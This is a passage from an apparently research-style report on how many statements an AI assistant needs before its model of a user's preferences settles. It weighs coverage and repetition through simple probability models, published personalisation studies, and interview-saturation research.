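To check whether a summary depends on one or two remarks, which reruns can't show, the tester can build one model from statements one, three, five and seven and another from two, four and six, and compare their predictions. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) does something similar with people's written answers about how they feel. It assigns alternate sentences or words to two halves, scores each half and correlates the scores across participants. Because each half contains only half the text, the paper applies the formula above with $k = 2$, which raises a correlation of 0.6, for example, to 0.75. The correction needs scores from many people, so for a single user the tester can only count how often the two models' predictions agree.

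In the running example, only one half would contain "cut the background, she was in the meeting", so the two models might disagree about colleagues who missed a meeting. But they would agree about clients, because every statement in both halves is about emails to colleagues.

Reordering the statements tests whether the result depends on their order. The regression gives the same weights in any order, so it always passes. CIPHER could fail, because the description it uses for one email can carry over to the next. For a summariser that reads all the statements at once, a different result after shuffling suggests that position in the list matters more than it should. Order should matter, however, when a user has changed their mind. "Shorter" followed a month later by "these are too short now" means something different in reverse, so a good summary should change too.

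### When to stop

A preference model has converged when every later change to it is small, so nobody can confirm convergence at the time. A stopping rule is a guess based on recent updates, and one update that leaves the model largely unchanged is weak evidence. Suppose one statement in ten would change the model substantially, and that such statements arrive at random. The next statement would leave the model largely unchanged 90% of the time, the next three would do so 73% of the time, and the next ten 35%. The chance of such a run falls below 10% only at 22 updates. Requiring three unchanged updates mostly protects against stopping because of a single fluke.

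A rule that compares each model only with the previous one can also miss slow drift. If each update changes the prediction for a different one of 20 test cases, successive models always agree on 95% of cases, but after ten updates half the predictions have changed. Comparing the latest model with one from five or ten statements earlier would reveal the drift.

Kim and colleagues' second study shows that parts of a profile can settle at different times. Three people used the researchers' system for their own tasks over three to four days, in six or seven sessions each. The system profiled six aspects of how each person liked to be asked for input, such as how finished the interface should look at that point and how strongly it should press for an answer. It inferred these from clicks and survey answers, so the results are only loosely comparable to inference from free-text statements. The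 researchers re-estimated each profile from the first session, the first two, the first three and so on, and noted when each aspect stopped changing. Several aspects had settled by the second session for all three people, but the preferred level of finish changed at session five for one person and session seven for another. Whether they wanted to respond to a rough sketch depended on what it showed. Freezing the whole profile after session three would have fixed that aspect too early for two of the three people.

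The system also began using the profiles in session four to decide what to ask, so some of the later stability may reflect the selection of what to show. A largely settled profile didn't help much in predicting what people would do. Data from each person's own first three sessions predicted their later responses to the system's prompts slightly better than everyone's combined data for two people, and slightly worse for the third. This individual data was more useful for predicting how people felt about being asked.

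The calculation above assumed, optimistically, that revealing statements arrive at random. But *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined large logs of real conversations and found that a person's messages become more alike from session to session. The trend almost disappeared when the researchers shuffled the sessions. Users may also stop correcting the assistant for reasons unrelated to the summary. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that people reword their requests to get better results, and that they use a model less after seeing it make mistakes. The email user might start adding "keep it short" to every request, or go back to writing client emails by hand, and in both cases the summary would stay unchanged.

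A preference model that has been changing little can start changing again when the topic changes. *LikeBench* (2025), a test that uses invented user profiles, scores assistants on how much a user would like their replies. The scores drop at the start of each session and then recover, which *LikeBench* attributes to the change of topic between sessions. A model can also change little because it is designed to give each new message less weight than the last, as in *ProfiLLM* (2025).

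A count of updates that left the model unchanged means little without a record of what the statements were about. If a user says "shorter" ten times about emails to colleagues, the model has had one real chance to change, compared with ten if the remarks had covered ten kinds of email. Estimating what the user hasn't yet mentioned is a separate problem, but an assistant can at least record why it stopped. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes a program that asks people to compare options two at a time and reports whether it stopped because its estimated chance of error was low enough or because it reached a limit on questions. An assistant that writes emails might similarly record "no change over the last five statements, all about emails to colleagues".

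## How many statements does it take?

There is no single number, and the closest published figures measure different things. In a test with real people, a program given about five free-text answers chose what the person wanted roughly 84% of the time. In a study of choices between two responses, accuracy stopped rising after three choices. Both figures depend heavily on the task and on what the program already knew about people in general, and neither shows when a summary of someone's preferences stops changing.

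### Free-text answers from real people

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, built CLIPR, a system that learns rules for a household robot from a short conversation. CLIPR starts with example requests, each with several acceptable actions, but has no information about which action the user would prefer. A language model looks for a difference between the actions that the user hasn't yet addressed, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and generates a question about it for the user. This repeats until the model rates the user's answers as sufficient or has no questions left. It then summarizes the user's preferences in a numbered list of rules.

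A single answer can supply more than one rule. In an excerpt from the user study, a participant answered CLIPR's question about what kind of cold drink they liked by saying plain or lightly sweet, and added that the robot should avoid caffeine after 2 pm. The question wasn't about the time of day, and it would probably take several choices between drinks to discover that it mattered.

Thirty people aged 18 to 30 answered up to five open questions, and the test covered seven kinds of preference. CLIPR then chose actions in 14 scenarios that resembled the examples and 41 that involved new objects or settings. Hyk and Saisubramanian compared it with CIPHER, which learns from corrections, and with GATE, an older method that asks similar questions but gives the model the raw conversation instead of a list of rules.

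| Method | Familiar scenarios | Unfamiliar scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| CIPHER | 61.4% | 80.5% |
| No information about preferences (separate run without participants) | 55.4% | 78.7% |

In unfamiliar scenarios, a model that knew nothing about the user's preferences still chose correctly almost 79% of the time (last row), so five answers can't have contributed much. The familiar scenarios are more informative, since CLIPR scored almost 29 points higher than an uninformed model.

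GATE also had up to five answers, but it scored 14.5 points lower than CLIPR on the familiar scenarios. Part of the difference may come from CLIPR writing the answers up as rules. But CLIPR could also ask for clarification when its accuracy dropped during the test, so some participants probably gave it more than five answers. The study doesn't separate these two explanations.

Five answers also worked much better for some people than for others. The standard deviation across participants was 19.7 points on the familiar scenarios, although each person faced only 14 of them, so one mistake lowered a score by about seven points. Hyk and Saisubramanian also held a preference profile fixed across the three methods, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves unclear how far the answers reflected participants' own tastes.

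With a simulated user and up to 15 questions, GATE got every familiar scenario right. The improvement from 69.5% to 100% may not be due only to the extra ten questions, because the user also changed. The simulated user answered from a written profile and had instructions never to invent a preference, while real people forget things, change their minds and misunderstand questions. On three other sets of tasks, GATE did worse with five questions than with 15. Those comparisons all used simulated users, so they are better evidence that five questions weren't enough for GATE.

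The study reports CLIPR's accuracy only after the whole conversation, so it gives no learning curve and can't show whether the third answer mattered more than the fifth. When CLIPR stops early, it relies on the language model's own assessment that it has learned enough, which is a weaker test than checking whether its predictions have stopped changing.

### Free-text feedback from simulated users

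*COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of feedback. Each of its 256 simulated users made 51 requests, three in each of 17 subject areas. After each reply, the user gave feedback with a probability of 25%, 50% or 75%, or about 13, 26 or 38 remarks per user. Every remark came with a numerical score. The test used a fourth request from each area, which involved no new kinds of preference.

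One method had a language model summarise the user's history in words and gave the summary to the assistant. COPE instead represents each user by ten "virtual tokens", strings of numbers placed before the request as if they were words. It adjusts these numbers so that the assistant's model better predicts what the user will write about a reply, and it also trains the model to predict the user's score. If the user says nothing, the model trains on its own predicted score instead.

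Scores are out of 10 and combine how well the reply fitted the user's preferences with whether it completed the task. Without personalisation, the score was 2.36.

| Method | About 13 remarks | About 26 remarks | About 38 remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summary | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| Text summary, with a trained assistant | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| COPE, with relevant past interactions | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

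The text summary gained 1.21 points with a history of 13 remarks and only another 0.12 with 25 more. The experiment tested nothing between zero and 13 remarks, so the gains could have levelled off anywhere in that range.

Thirteen remarks left much about a user's preferences unsaid. With three requests per area and feedback on a quarter of them, the chance that an area gets no remark is $0.75^3$, or 42%, so a typical user would have said nothing about seven of the 17 areas. With feedback on three quarters of requests, the expected number of such areas is below one. Scores hardly changed at the higher feedback rate, even though users commented on many more areas.

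Preferences in one area may help predict those in another. For instance, some of the users who liked business or first-class travel also tended to share tastes in music and games. The requests may also have revealed preferences, because a program wrote them from each user's true profile. Or the assistant, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, may have been unable to use more complete information about the user.

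The last row of the table gives some support to that third explanation. When Cao and colleagues added six relevant past interactions to each request, COPE's score with 13 remarks rose by 0.50, about three times the gain from tripling the number of remarks. The history therefore still contained useful information that COPE on its own had failed to use. A flat curve can mean that the method has stopped extracting information that the user is still providing.

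Cao and colleagues also plot progress from one request to the next. The share of replies that completed the task rose quickly over the first 20 requests and then levelled off, while the fit with users' preferences improved more slowly before the gains tapered off. All 256 users trained the same underlying model, so these curves don't show how quickly it would learn from one user alone. After 20 requests each, they had provided 5,120 interactions. Some of the improvement came from learning to do the tasks and to personalise in general, which would also benefit a new user who hadn't yet said anything.

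### Choices and past documents

The clearest evidence of how accuracy changes over the first few examples comes from choices by real people. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used data from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two responses to a question and pick the better one. Its model takes a few of a user's earlier choices and writes a description of what that person seems to value in the situation at hand. It then turns the description into scoring criteria and uses them to predict which of two new responses the person chose, a task where random guessing would be right half the time.

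The model was right 59.8% of the time when given one earlier choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues argue that three choices are the minimum needed to check whether someone is consistent, and used three in the rest of their experiments.

The curve is imprecise, with standard errors of 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. If the runs are roughly independent, the difference between three and four choices could plausibly range from a five-point loss to a gain of nearly five points. The jump from two to three is too large to dismiss as noise, but a gradual rise beyond three would be easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each number of choices, so the curve compares four models rather than following one model as it learns about a person.

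Scores follow a similar curve when assistants work from a person's past documents. In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants different numbers of items from a person's history and had them answer new questions from that person. The questions came from LaMP-QA, a test built from online question-and-answer forums. A language model judged whether each answer covered what the person needed. Scores rose quickly with the first few items and then levelled off. Adding more items sometimes lowered scores slightly, which Su, Liu and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or competing preferences in the longer history.

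The paper's method is meant to limit this problem. It starts with a list of 13 general considerations, such as whether an answer suits the person's existing knowledge or usual style. The program removes one consideration at a time and measures how much this lowers the probability the model assigns to its draft answer and to its earlier judgement of what is relevant. It keeps the considerations whose removal lowers these probabilities most. This worked better than using the whole list, particularly when the history was short.

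The first few documents probably help so much partly because assistants in these tests usually retrieve the documents most relevant to the current question. If they rank them well, the most useful ones come first and each later one adds less. An assistant that learns from remarks has to take them in the order the user makes them, so the email user's most useful remark, the one about clients, might be the eighth or the eightieth.

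### How much a remark reveals compared with a choice

The comment "too long" seems to reveal more about a user's preferences than a choice between two drafts. Suppose the email user dislikes exactly one of a draft's eight features, each equally likely. Naming the feature provides $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information, while a choice between two drafts provides at most one bit. The assistant would need three choices to identify the feature even if each choice ruled out half of the remaining features, and it would usually need more because ordinary drafts differ in several ways at once.

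But the remark could apply to this one email, to everything the assistant writes, or to something in between. If four such scopes are equally likely, the assistant needs two more bits of information to identify the right one. Hearing "shorter" about another colleague's email would supply only part of that information.

Real feedback gives a less favourable picture of free text. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been through peer review, analyses HelpSteer3, a dataset that contains people's preferences between responses as well as scores and written comments. The analysis uses mutual information, which measures how much a piece of feedback $F$ reduces uncertainty about something else, $Y$:

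$$I(Y;F) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid F)$$

$Y$ is the response the annotators preferred overall, and $F$ is their feedback. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing the feedback, and $H(Y \mid F)$ is the uncertainty afterwards. Simple choices contained most of the information needed to recover $Y$, and scores and comments added only a modest amount.

This is consistent with the calculation about the email, because the two concern different quantities. When the aim is to learn which of two existing responses people preferred, a choice gives the answer almost directly, and an explanation adds little. But an assistant has to predict what someone will think of a draft it hasn't written yet, and knowing the reason for a preference helps with that. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* similarly notes that choices can establish a general direction but that stylistic requirements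 need richer feedback. The analysis also pools the annotators' preferences, so we can't use it to estimate how many choices one person's remark would replace.

COPE provides a more personal comparison, though its users are simulated. When Cao and colleagues removed the step that learns from the wording of remarks, COPE's score fell only from 4.69 to 4.57. When they also removed the step that learns to predict the user's numerical scores, it fell to 3.36. The wording may have mattered somewhat more than the first drop suggests, because the model still sometimes saw the remarks while learning to predict scores. Even so, the remarks added little once the user's scores were available.

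The early rounds of LILO, which turns free text into comparisons, suggested the opposite, but its simulated user explained far more than most people say about a draft. An assistant may well learn as much from a long explanation as from a dozen choices, but it could learn less from a user's seventh request for "shorter" than from a single choice.

### Why "three to five examples" is not a general answer

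It would be a poor rule for an assistant to treat three to five examples as enough, even though these curves bend early, because where they bend depends on several things besides the user.

Most of what these personalised models get right seems to be what people commonly prefer. Zhang and colleagues also tested an ordinary reward model, a program that scores responses, after training it on the choices of Chatbot Arena users in general. With no information about the individual, it was right 67.2% of the time. Their personalised model did worse than that with one or two of the person's own choices, and only 5.5 points better with three. On PRISM, a second dataset with 720 users, personalising with three choices improved accuracy by just two points.

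Some methods make deliberate use of this. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, represent a user's taste as a weighted sum of shared scoring functions:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x, y)$$

Here $r_i$ is the value that user $i$ places on response $y$ to request $x$. Each $\phi_k$ is a scoring function common to all users, and $w_{i,k}$ is the weight user $i$ gives it. For emails, one function might score brevity and another formality, but in practice the program learns the functions, and they may not match such simple qualities. Every new user starts with the same weights, which the program adjusts in a few small steps to fit the user's first choices. During training, the program repeats this adjustment for many users and searches for the starting weights from which it works best. This approach, known as meta-learning, aims to learn more from a user's first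 few choices.

How much a good starting point changes the curve is easy to work out in a simplified case. Suppose a preference is a single number that varies across users with variance $\tau^2$, and each statement reveals it with an error of variance $\sigma^2$. If the program knows the average user and combines that knowledge with $n$ statements in the best way, its expected squared error is

$$E_n = \frac{\tau^2 \sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2}$$

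These examples use $\sigma^2 = 1$. If users differ a lot ($\tau^2 = 1$), the error falls from 1 with no statements to 0.17 after five and 0.10 after nine. If users are much alike ($\tau^2 = 0.1$), the error starts at 0.10 and falls only to 0.07 after five statements. The second curve looks flat almost from the start, although the program has learned very little about the individual.

This makes the estimates less accurate for unusual users. With $\tau^2 = 0.1$, one statement moves the program's estimate, on average, only 9% of the way from the average user's preferences to the real user's, and it takes ten statements to get halfway. An average over all users would hide the problem because unusual users are rare. Cai and colleagues try to correct for it by giving extra weight during training to users whose preferences are hard to learn, and they report better results than earlier methods on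 datasets of people's choices. In the email example, assuming that users generally like short emails might help the assistant settle on "brief" after a single remark, but it would also make it harder to learn that this user wants clients to get long ones.

The task also matters. In their simulations, Hyk and Saisubramanian allowed CLIPR up to ten questions on each of three sets of household tasks (elsewhere the paper implies a limit of 15). It chose correctly in 83.3% of kitchen tasks, 67.1% of tasks that involved fetching an object and 47.8% of tidying tasks. Without any information about preferences, the models scored 50.3%, 30.8% and 28.0%. The fetching tasks required complete rankings within each category. Four soft drinks have 24 possible orders, and even after the user has named a favourite, six remain. The tidying tasks were harder because each offered eight places to put an object,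 and only the user's preferred one counted as correct. Ten answers can't cover every household object, so the program has to infer a general pattern.

An assistant may also need more statements from a user when the task changes. When Cao and colleagues switched their simulated users to new subject areas, COPE's scores dropped at once, even though it had kept everything it had learned about each user, and then recovered quickly.

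A different method can raise the level at which accuracy plateaus without any new evidence about the person. With the same three choices, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.9% by having their model interpret each user 16 times and combining the results with those for eight similar users. That gain is larger than any they found from adding a fourth choice. In the tests by Su and colleagues, giving Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, the ten most relevant items from a person's history raised its score from 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale of 0 to 1. With the same amount of history, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 0.49 to 0.65, almost twice the gain. Accuracy can also stay flat because a method fails to update on new evidence.

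The number of statements needed also depends on the outcome measured. All the curves here measure success at a task, which can level off while the summary is still changing. Suppose the email user's summary changes from "brief" to "no more than three sentences". If every test offers one draft of two sentences and another of two pages, both versions will predict the same choices, so the score will stay the same. The score can also rise while the summary stays the same, as when COPE's shared model gets better at using existing information about a user who has said nothing new.

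P-GenRM writes a new description of the user for each request, so it has no fixed summary whose stability could be measured. The closest thing to a stability curve is still Kim and colleagues' record of when each part of three people's profiles stopped changing.

In the email example, accuracy would reach 70% once the summary included "brief and informal", perhaps after two or three remarks. Further remarks about emails to colleagues would leave it at 70%, but a single remark about a client could raise it to 100%.

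## How does the variety of what a user says change the number needed?

Repetition raises the number of statements an assistant needs, because a repeated remark reveals no new preference. It can also make a preference summary look settled sooner. A simple model quantifies both effects, but there is little evidence to test it against. The evidence comes from research interviews, simulated users, and chat logs that show how often people give feedback but not which preferences it concerns.

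### A user with ten preferences

Suppose the email user has ten preferences, one for each combination of five qualities (length, formality, background, greeting and sign-off) and two kinds of recipient (colleagues and clients). Each statement reveals exactly one preference, and no statement depends on the ones before it. If a statement has probability $p_i$ of revealing preference $i$, the chance that $n$ statements all miss that preference is $(1-p_i)^n$. The expected number of preferences revealed is therefore

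$$C_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right]$$

If all ten are equally likely, ten statements reveal $10\,(1-0.9^{10})$, or 6.5 on average. Coverage is then 65%.

Revealing every preference takes much longer. When $j$ preferences remain, a statement reveals one of them with probability $j/10$, so the average wait for the next one is $10/j$ statements. The total is

$$T = 10\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 29$$

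The first seven preferences take about 11 statements and the last three about 18.

Now suppose that half of all statements are about the length of emails to colleagues, and that the other nine preferences share the rest equally. Ten statements then reveal

$$\left(1-0.5^{10}\right)+9\left[1-\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{10}\right] \approx 4.9$$

and revealing all ten takes about 51 statements.

The number of separate preferences also affects how many statements are needed. If the user wanted the same things in emails to colleagues and clients, there would be only five preferences to learn, and about 11 statements spread equally among them would reveal them all. An assistant can't know in advance whether a user has five preferences or ten.

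The model underestimates how much an assistant learns from statements that reveal several preferences at once, like the answer about cold drinks in which a participant also ruled out caffeine after 2 pm. If every statement revealed two different preferences at random, ten statements would reveal 8.9 of the ten preferences on average, but a statement like "shorter" reveals one at most.

### Why repetition looks like convergence

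If a repeated remark leaves the preference model unchanged, the model changes only when a statement reveals something new. After $n$ statements, the chance that the next one does so is

$$U_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i\,(1-p_i)^n$$

The table compares three users who each have ten preferences but differ in how often they express each one. In every row, the nine less common preferences are equally likely.

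| Share of statements about the most common preference | Preferences revealed by ten statements | Chance that the eleventh reveals a new one | Average number of statements to reveal all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (even spread) | 6.5 | 35% | 29 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 28% | 51 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 9% | 255 |

The user in the last row has revealed only two of ten preferences, yet their summary looks the most stable. There is about a 75% chance that the next three statements all leave it unchanged, so a rule that stops after three unchanged updates would usually stop here, with eight preferences still unknown.

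Early on, the user who repeats one complaint seems easier to learn about than the user who raises many different points. After 20 statements, however, the chance of hearing something new is 12% for the user who raises many points (first row) and 16% for the user who repeats one complaint (second row), because the user with many points has nearly run out of new ones.

Low coverage would matter less if users commented most on the preferences that they needed most often. If nearly everything the user writes is a note to a colleague and length is the only recurring problem, the eight missing preferences may seldom come up. But a user can also keep mentioning a topic because the assistant keeps getting it wrong.

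### Variety of topic, context and wording

A user's statements can vary in topic, context or wording, but only variety in topic and context adds coverage. "Too long" and "less formal" differ in topic. "Too long" about an email to a colleague differs in context from the same remark about an email to a client. "Too long", "shorter" and "trim this" differ only in wording if all three are about emails to colleagues.

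If the seven statements in the running example concern only length, formality and background in emails to colleagues, they cover three of the ten preferences. Seven evenly spread statements would cover 5.2 on average.

New wording can still help an assistant check that it has understood a remark. Some phrases that look like rewordings also change the context by adding a limit, as "she was in the meeting" did. A program that measured variety by counting different words would probably mistake "trim this" for new information. It would also miss the most useful remark this user could make, which might be "longer" about a client's email, even if the user had once said "longer" about a colleague's.

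A user's preferences can depend heavily on context, at least in the profiles that researchers invent. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) tested a memory system called VARS on simulated users with an average of 43 preferences each, all written as rules with conditions. One user wants three sentences or fewer after saying "quick question", but a detailed derivation when the topic is complex mathematics. In that user's printed profile, 27 of the 43 rules belong to groups like this, where the right way to handle one quality depends on the situation. A summary that turned the first rule stated from each group into a general one would be wrong about the others.

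### Estimating the chance of something new

An assistant doesn't know the probabilities $p_i$, but it can estimate $U_n$ from the statements it already has. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $N_1$ is the number of topics that the user has raised exactly once. Suppose that 12 statements include five about length, four about formality and one each about background, greetings and sign-offs. Three topics have come up once, so the chance that the next statement raises something new is roughly 3/12, or 0.25.

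If the 12 statements could have come in any order, any of them could have been the last. The last one would have raised a new topic only if no other statement shared its topic, which is true of three of the 12. A thirteenth statement should therefore have about a 3 in 12 chance, or slightly less, of raising a new topic.

With so few statements, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to a half. The estimate also depends on how the assistant divides remarks into topics. If greetings and sign-offs count as one topic, background is the only topic that has come up just once, and the estimate falls to 8%. Misreadings can raise the estimate. The small model that extracts preferences for VARS found 97.5% of the labelled preferences in a test, but only 37.7% of what it extracted matched a label. If false preferences tend to appear only once each, they would make a repetitive user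 look varied.

More seriously, the estimate leaves out preferences the user would never voice, because their $p_i$ is zero. If the email user writes all client emails by hand, the estimate could fall to zero while half of the ten preferences remain unknown.

The estimate can also miss preferences that the user would voice later. When the seven statements in the running example are grouped by recipient, no recipient comes up just once, so the estimated chance of a new kind of recipient is zero. But even if 30% of the user's remarks were about clients, seven in a row about colleagues would happen about 8% of the time. A low estimate is therefore a poor reason to stop looking for new preferences, though a high one is a good reason to expect more changes.

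### Saturation in interview research

In interview research, *saturation* is the point at which further interviews yield little or nothing new. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, measured it in 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV, recruited among sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria. The interviews covered how the women talked about sex and how honestly people answer researchers' questions about it. The researchers analysed six interviews at a time and counted the new codes, or labels for themes, that each batch required.

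The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 80 codes, the next six another 20 and the remaining 18 only nine. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five more, only one of which was new in substance. Common codes tended to appear early. Of the 36 most widespread, 34 came up in the first six interviews, compared with about 59% of the other 78.

The coverage formula predicts that rarer themes take more people to find. If a share $q$ of people would mention a theme, the chance that at least one of $n$ people mentions it is $1-(1-q)^n$. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) cites a calculation by Galvin that a theme shared by 55% of people has a greater than 99% chance of appearing among six of them. For a theme shared by 10%, the formula gives a 47% chance with six people.

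The result doesn't mean that 12 remarks are enough for an assistant. Each of the 60 interviews contained many remarks and came from a different person. The interviewers also asked everyone the same main questions in the same order, so every interview covered every subject area. The email user gets no such questions and comments only on whatever draft is on the screen.

The finding that similar people and narrow questions lead to saturation sooner probably carries over to assistants. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson noted that their participants were fairly alike and their aims focused. In a later study across several cultures, Hagaman and Wutich needed fewer than 16 interviews at each of four sites, but 20 to 40 to find themes that cut across the sites. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative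 Interviews* adds that less structured questions and less knowledgeable participants may also require more interviews. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes a similar principle, called information power, by which a study needs fewer participants if it has a narrow aim, a specific group of people and good conversations with them. By these standards, an assistant is poorly placed to learn everything a user wants from stray remarks, but better placed to learn how the user likes emails to colleagues.

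The Nigerian interviews are an exception, because they added almost nothing even though they came from a new country. Similarly, if the email user wants the same things in emails to clients and to suppliers, remarks about suppliers would add little coverage.

The percentages in these studies are based only on the codes found by the last interview. The first 12 Ghanaian interviews produced 92% of the codes found in all 30, which isn't the same as 92% of everything the women might have said. Guest, Namey and Chen point out that a measure of this kind always reaches 100% by the last interview. An assistant could easily repeat this flaw by measuring coverage against only the topics it had found so far, in which case it would report full coverage after one remark.

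Guest, Namey and Chen instead divide the number of new themes in the latest two or three interviews by the number found in the first four to six. They suggest treating a ratio of 5% or less, or a stricter 0%, as evidence of saturation. The email user's first six statements raised three topics. If the next three statements were all "shorter", the ratio would be 0/3, which meets the stricter standard even though the user hasn't mentioned clients.

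Aiming for less than full coverage may be more realistic. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, redefine saturation as finding the most salient items, which many people mention, instead of every item. By this standard, an assistant would need to learn the preferences that come up often but could miss rare ones. However, the preferences a user mentions most may not be the ones that matter most to them. For example, one careless email to a client could do more harm than 20 wordy notes to colleagues.

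An assistant might also want to hear a preference twice before treating it as a lasting rule. Guest, Namey and Chen describe a tool by Fugard and Potts that calculates the sample needed to hear a theme more than once. A researcher needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of hearing a theme twice when 10% of people hold it, compared with 16 for hearing it once. The same arithmetic applies to a preference that accounts for 10% of a user's statements, so waiting for a second mention nearly doubles the number of statements needed.

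### Feedback in real conversations

Real users give feedback often, at least in longer conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations from two public collections. People in WildChat used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, while those in LMSYS mostly came to test and compare chatbots. A message counted as feedback if it praised the last reply, rephrased the request, said that the reply was wrong, explained how to correct it or asked for something missing.

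| Position of the user's message | WildChat: messages with feedback | LMSYS: messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 of 34 | 43 of 74 |
| Third | 24 of 30 | 26 of 32 |
| Fourth | 26 of 29 | 13 of 17 |
| Fifth or later | 85 of 86 | 24 of 25 |

Most of the feedback was negative. The LMSYS rates may be too high for chats in general, because those conversations came from a set that other researchers had already annotated for feedback. The chatbots also date from around 2023, and users of current assistants may have less to correct.

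Many of these messages probably don't state lasting preferences. For example, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as feedback, but it may concern only that plot. The labels also record the kind of feedback and not its subject, so they can't show how many of a user's preferences the messages covered.

The table suggests that feedback comes in clusters. The 34 WildChat conversations contained 165 messages with feedback, almost five each, and more than half of these came at the fifth message or later. Remarks in one conversation usually concern one task, so they may cover new topics but seldom new contexts. If a user works in ten equally common contexts and each conversation contains five remarks, all from one context, thirty remarks would cover 4.7 contexts on average, compared with 9.6 if each remark came from a randomly chosen context. The number of conversations is therefore probably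 a better guide than the number of remarks to how many contexts an assistant has seen.

The number needed also rises when an assistant misses feedback. When Liu, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to label whole conversations, it found only 35.9% of the messages with feedback. If an assistant noticed that share of remarks at random, a user with ten equally likely preferences would need about 82 remarks to convey them all, instead of 29. Current models are likely to do much better.

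### A simulated user who repeats ten preferences

VARS appears to measure coverage directly. Its simulated users correct the assistant when a reply violates one of their preferences. Hao and colleagues list the preferences that came up for one user in 20 sessions of difficult mathematics problems. The user made 48 corrections but revealed only ten of 43 preferences. If all 43 had been equally likely to come up, the coverage formula would predict about 29.

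But the ten rules that came up are the first ten in the printed profile. They include rules about error handling in code and writing documentation, which are odd to bring up in a mathematics session. The rules for algebra and calculus are further down the list and never came up. The simulating model probably used mainly the top of its instructions, so the figure is poor evidence of how much a real user would reveal.

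It still illustrates the limit of the Good-Turing estimate well. If only those ten preferences could come up, and all were equally likely, 48 corrections would reveal 9.9 of them on average. Hardly any would have come up only once, so the estimated chance of something new would be below 1%, even though 33 of the 43 preferences would still be unknown.

Users may also repeat a preference because the assistant failed to follow it the first time. Each revealed preference came up almost five times on average, and Hao and colleagues note that their small conversational model often failed to follow stored rules. If an assistant followed each preference perfectly after the first remark, the user would have no reason to repeat it. In the ten-preference model, every statement would then reveal a new preference, and ten statements would be enough instead of 29. The number of statements needed therefore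 depends partly on how well the assistant follows the preferences it has already been given.

### When a similar record stops helping

How much a piece of evidence helps depends on what the assistant already has. Liu, Qiu and colleagues apply this idea in *Less Is Personal* (2026), using a program that selects records from a person's past, such as product reviews or headlines they have written, to help a language model with a new task. The program adds one record at a time and stops when it predicts that no further record will help enough to justify adding it. They argue that an initially useful record can become redundant once the program has added a similar one.

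Their main results fit this argument but don't test it separately. When the model received a fixed number of records, quality was highest with five and slightly lower with ten. The share of cases in which the records made the result worse than having none rose from 23.2% to 31.7%. When the researchers forced the program to add one record after it would have stopped, this helped in 18.0% of cases and hurt in 16.9%. With three more records, it helped in 9.9% and hurt in 35.9%.

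Redundancy alone would make the results level off, so conflicting or irrelevant records probably contributed to the decline. The VARS experiments with simulated users hinted at a similar effect. When Hao and colleagues gave their assistant every preference the program had extracted, it completed 50.9% of tasks, compared with 54.3% with no memory. Both results concern how much information a model should receive for one request, and a record that is useless for one request may be essential for another.

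Repetition soon adds little accuracy. With $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$, the error formula from the previous section becomes $1/(1+n)$, so the first statement reduces the expected error by 0.5 and the seventh by only 0.02.

Suppose the user's preferred length for colleagues says nothing about the preferred length for clients, and that 70% of emails go to colleagues. Seven statements about colleagues leave an average error of

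$$0.7 \times \frac{1}{8} + 0.3 \times 1 \approx 0.39$$

If one of the seven remarks were about a client instead of a colleague, the error would fall to 0.25. The best split, four about colleagues and three about clients, would reduce it only to about 0.22, so most of the benefit of variety comes from the first remark in a new context. Each remark about colleagues still makes the estimate for colleagues a little more precise.

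### Preferences that users don't mention

People can have many more wishes than they volunteer. Before the two studies described earlier, Kim and colleagues showed ten people a set of AI-generated interfaces for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter and planning an event. They asked each person what they would keep, what they would change and whether they would actually make the change. The participants made 332 requests, about 33 each. The largest group (123) concerned how a component behaved, such as letting the user enter their own figures. The others concerned how it represented information (58), how dense it was (52), its form (42), whether it should exist at all (34) and what it emphasised (23).

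Seven requests drawn at random from the 332 would include only about four of these six types. Even that overstates the coverage, because requests of the same type could be quite different. For example, one participant wanted a budget pie chart to expand to show more detail, a second wanted a plain list instead, and a third rejected the chart because the proportions didn't matter to him.

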